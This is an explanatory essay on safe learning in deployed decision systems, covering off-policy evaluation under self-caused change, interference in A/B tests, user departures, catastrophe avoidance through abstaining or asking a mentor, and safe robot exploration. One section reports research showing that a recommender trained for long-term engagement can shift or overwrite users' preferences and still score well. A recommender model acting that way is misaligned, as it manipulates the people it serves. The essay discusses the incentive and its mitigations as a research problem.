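*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes active change, which the learner's own actions cause, from passive change, which has outside causes. In the paper's example, a robot can walk to its task for a reward of 8 or run for a reward of 10, but running wears out its motors and lowers both rewards the next day. A method that tracks only passive change will choose to run every day, because running always earns more on the day itself.

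The OPEN method estimates how a new policy's performance would change from one period to the next if that policy were in use. It uses one importance weight to adjust the later period's results to the new policy's actions, and another to adjust for the earlier period's actions, which helped to cause the change. Noise in the estimates would make a trend look flatter than it is, so OPEN first uses each period's estimate to predict the next and then fits the trend to these smoother predictions.

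In one simulation, the recorded policy mostly chose walking, and the new policy chose running more often. Performance had declined slowly in the log, and OPEN correctly predicted a faster decline after release. It usually predicted better than methods that ignored change or allowed only for passive change, although its estimates varied a lot when change was rapid. OPEN assumes that performance changes according to a fixed rule and that past performance is enough to predict the next change. That would not hold if users put up with pushy reminders for a year and then suddenly lost patience. OPEN also gives no confidence bound for its forecast.

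Performance may even rise while the learner changes what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender could completely overwrite its users' preferences and still score well on engagement. Training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement creates an incentive to do this, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

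They propose training a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change preferences before anyone releases it. An operator can then compare these changes with "safe shifts", such as the way preferences would develop if the recommendations were random. The distance between the two is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ describes the item the user chose, $u_t$ the user's preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences the user would otherwise have had. If someone now values celebrity news at 8 but would otherwise have valued it at 3, an engagement measure records 8, while $D$ counts the difference of 5 against the recommender.

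In an experiment with simulated users, the long-term recommender moved most users towards the same preferences. A short-term recommender, which considered only the next click, did so less strongly. On a measure that included the penalty for unsafe shifts, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The experiment assumed that the researchers knew how preferences lead to choices. The penalty also applies to harmless changes, such as developing a taste for good music that random recommendations would rarely have offered.

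Someone still has to decide which changes in users the guarantee should allow, and a better forecast alone would not settle that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when it can influence its users' preferences. Each one either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious.

### When one user's message affects another user

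Suppose a clinic has 500 appointments for 1,000 users. With the old reminder, 500 users try to book and all of them get an appointment. In an A/B test, half of the users receive a new reminder that prompts 56% of them to try to book, and they respond faster than the others. They take 280 appointments, which leaves 220 for the 250 users in the other group who try to book. The test shows that 56% of users with the new reminder get an appointment, compared with 44% of users with the old one. But if the clinic sends the new reminder to everyone, 560 users will compete for 500 appointments, and 50% of all users will get one, the same as before.

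Statisticians call this interference, and random assignment does not remove it. Farias, Li and colleagues studied it on the Chinese video platform Douyin in *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023). Douyin wanted to know whether high-definition livestreams would keep viewers watching longer, but creators with and without the feature compete for the same viewers' time. In a simplified example, a viewer has 30 minutes and would spend 20 on a high-definition video but 15 on an ordinary one. Comparing the two kinds of video favours high definition, even though the viewer leaves after 30 minutes either way.

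Their remedy credits each video with all the viewing time from its start until the viewer leaves, instead of only the time spent on that video. In the example, both kinds then receive the same credit and the estimated effect is zero. Let $\eta$ be a limit on how much the feature can change the probabilities of what state the viewer is in next. The error of the simple comparison can be proportional to $\eta$, as can the effect itself. The error of the corrected estimate is at most

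$$H^3 r_{\max}\eta^2,$$

where $H$ is a limit on the expected number of videos in a session and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward from one video. The correction therefore helps most when the feature changes viewers' behaviour only slightly.

Farias and colleagues implemented the method on Douyin's platform and tested its accuracy in a large simulator. The simple comparison was off by at least nine times the true effect, and the new method reduced the mean squared error by 99% compared with the best alternative. The new method works because each viewer's session links the competing videos. In the clinic example, different people compete, so the service would need to follow the effects on all of them.

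Other methods assume limits on who can affect whom. *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference* (2023) divides people into groups and assumes effects stay within each group. This could work for households who discuss their reminders at home, but not for households competing for the same clinic's appointments. According to *Learning to target with network interference* (2026), several bandit methods instead assume a known network of connections. *Foresighted Online Policy Optimization with Interference* (2025) includes each decision's effect on later users in its reward, so a learner can reject a message that helps its recipient but harms later users.

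Two policies can also interfere with each other even when their users don't affect one another. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes A/B tests in which both policies learn from the same pool of data. A policy that never explores could do well in such a test because it learns from the other policy's exploration. Once it replaced the other policy, that exploration would stop.

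### When users leave

Suppose a service has 1,000 users. The old reminder succeeds with 52% of 900 of them and 32% of the other 100, so the overall success rate is

$$\frac{900\times0.52+100\times0.32}{1{,}000}=0.50.$$

If the 100 quit because the reminders don't suit them, the rate among the remaining users is 0.52. The average rises even though the service has failed the people who left, and total bookings fall from 500 to 468.

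Departures can even give a conservative bandit more room to experiment. With a required success rate of 0.45, the original users add 50 to the exploration budget each time they all receive the old reminder. After the 100 have left, the other 900 add

$$900\times(0.52-0.45)=63.$$

The service can avoid this error by continuing to count everyone who started, scoring those who have left as zero. The success rate is then 0.468, which is still above 0.45, so the service also needs a limit on departures if it wants to protect the 100.

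*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) includes departures in the learning problem. Each user belongs to an unknown type, which determines how likely they are to click on each category of content and to leave. The learner's choices therefore affect how long it can serve each user. For example, if each message succeeds with probability $p$ and the user leaves with probability $q$ after each one, the expected number of successes per user is $p/q$. A message with a success rate of 0.50 and a departure rate of 0.05 produces ten successes per user on average. One with rates of 0.56 and 0.08 produces only seven, even though it would score higher in a test that measured success per message.

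This model assumes that a user's type stays the same, but the learner still has to discover which messages drive people away. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) studies users who leave once a service crosses an unknown threshold, for instance by sending too many notifications. A service that keeps sending more notifications finds a user's limit only when that user leaves. It can then use what it learned to treat later users better if their limits are similar. The paper leaves modeling users whose patience wears down gradually, and testing on real services, to future work.

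Departures can also cause more departures. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) models a platform where users leave if the recommendations do not match their interests, and creators leave if too few users watch them. One bad set of recommendations could drive away users, then the creators who depended on them, and then the users who came for those creators. Restoring the old recommendations would not bring any of them back.

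### Why later gains cannot repay lasting harm

Suppose a badly worded reminder could lead a patient to stop taking an essential medicine, and the service counts this harm as equal to 1,000 lost bookings. The exploration budget grows by 0.05 bookings each time the service sends the old reminder, so it would cover the harm after about 20,000 users. The cumulative constraint would then permit the badly worded reminder, even though other people's bookings don't help the patient it injures.

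Low regret has the same weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a crashed vehicle. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before, the chance of avoiding one throughout is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

If a learner has a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each round, its chance of staying safe for 1,000 rounds is about 37%. Ordinary regret bounds require only the average loss to approach zero, but preventing catastrophes requires the total risk over all rounds to stay small.

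A learner without prior knowledge cannot achieve this by trial and error. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, it cannot find out whether an untried action is very useful or disastrous without trying it. If it never tries the action, it may miss a large benefit.

Liaw and Plaut turn this argument into a proof. In a simple version with 1,000 rounds, an unfamiliar action either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time, while doing nothing always earns zero. If both possibilities are equally likely, the learner's expected regret is at least about 500 whether or not it ever tries the action. The loss from a single mistake grows with the number of rounds, so a longer run does not reduce the average regret per round.

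### Learning when to abstain

A learner can do better if some situations are familiar and it can safely decline to act in the others. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees a list of $n$ numbers describing each case and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. For the message service, abstaining could mean sending the old reminder, with the reward measuring the benefit compared with that reminder.

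The model measures how unfamiliar a case is by its distance from a typical case in which the policy is known to be beneficial, and assumes that expected rewards change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $L$ is 1, the policy can lose at most 5 on average in a case five units away. Losses are still unlimited overall, because cases can be arbitrarily far away.

The algorithm follows three rules:

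- It abstains whenever a case is more than about $\ln T$ units from the typical one, where $T$ is the total number of rounds.
- It divides the cases within that distance into small cubes and records the average reward of the policy in each.
- It uses the policy in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is below zero, and from then on it abstains in that cube.

For a million users and $L=1$, the expected loss from any single trial is at most about 14. The algorithm therefore still makes harmful mistakes, but it limits their size by refusing to experiment in very unfamiliar cases. The bound on its expected regret is the sum of two terms. Leaving out constants, the first is

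$$T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\cdot(\ln T)^{n+1}\cdot(L+\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The second is $T$ times the probability that a case is at least $\ln T$ units away. It covers the benefit that the learner may miss by abstaining in distant cases.

The average regret approaches zero, but slowly. With one feature, a million users and $L+\sigma^2=1$, the bound's first term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. A learner that always abstained could lose at most one million, so at this scale the bound doesn't show that learning is better than doing so, and the bound grows with more features.

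The guarantee also requires independent cases from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover users who change over time. The operator must know $L$ and the noise level in advance. If the operator sets $L$ too low, a case that seems close to a familiar one may be far more dangerous than the algorithm allows for. Abstaining must also be safe, which it may not be for a patient who needs treatment.

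### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical system, who shows what they would do in the current case. The learner never observes the risk itself and learns only from these answers. It compares its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout with the mentor's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{learner's action}).$$

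To reuse an answer, the learner has to assume that similar cases call for similar actions. If a nurse approves a reminder for a 60-year-old with heart disease, the same reminder should be almost as safe for a 61-year-old with the same condition. The added risk from copying the nurse's choice must be at most proportional to the difference between the two cases.

Even this assumption is not enough in general, because the mentor's behaviour might be too complicated to learn from occasional answers. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online problems, both the learner's regret and the share of cases where it needs help approach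 zero over time.

A learner can ask a mentor instead of trying dangerous actions itself, but it then becomes only about as safe as the mentor. Someone must also be available to answer. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, so if it referred even one in 10,000 to a person, people would have to answer over 40,000 questions a day. Liaw and Plaut developed their abstaining learner partly because a mentor may be unavailable or too expensive.

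### Returning to a safe policy in time

An existing safe policy can act as a permanent substitute for the mentor, provided that the learner returns to it before it is too late. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, develop a method for robots called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, obtained from earlier data or a simulator, and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost of each episode. Before each action, it checks whether

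$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, and $Q$ is a pessimistic prediction of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives later costs less weight. If the sum reaches the limit, the robot immediately switches to the cautious policy.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the cost so far is 0.4. If the proposed action and the recovery afterwards could add another 0.7, SOOPER rejects the action, even if the action alone would add only 0.1. Checking only the immediate cost would miss the danger of entering a situation where recovery has a high cost. SOOPER can still try risky plans in a learned simulation, where mistakes harm nobody.

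Wendl and colleagues prove that their method, SOOPER, keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes a cautious policy that is already safe, smooth changes in the environment and a model whose uncertainty range contains the true values. In tests on simulated tasks and a real robot, SOOPER was safer and performed better than the methods they compared it with.

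The method also assumes that each episode begins with a reset. An engineer can return a robot to its starting position, but a service cannot reset a patient who has stopped taking a medicine or a user who no longer trusts its messages. For such harms, the cautious policy would have to remain safe for the rest of that person's time with the service, and the prediction of future harm would have to cover the same period.
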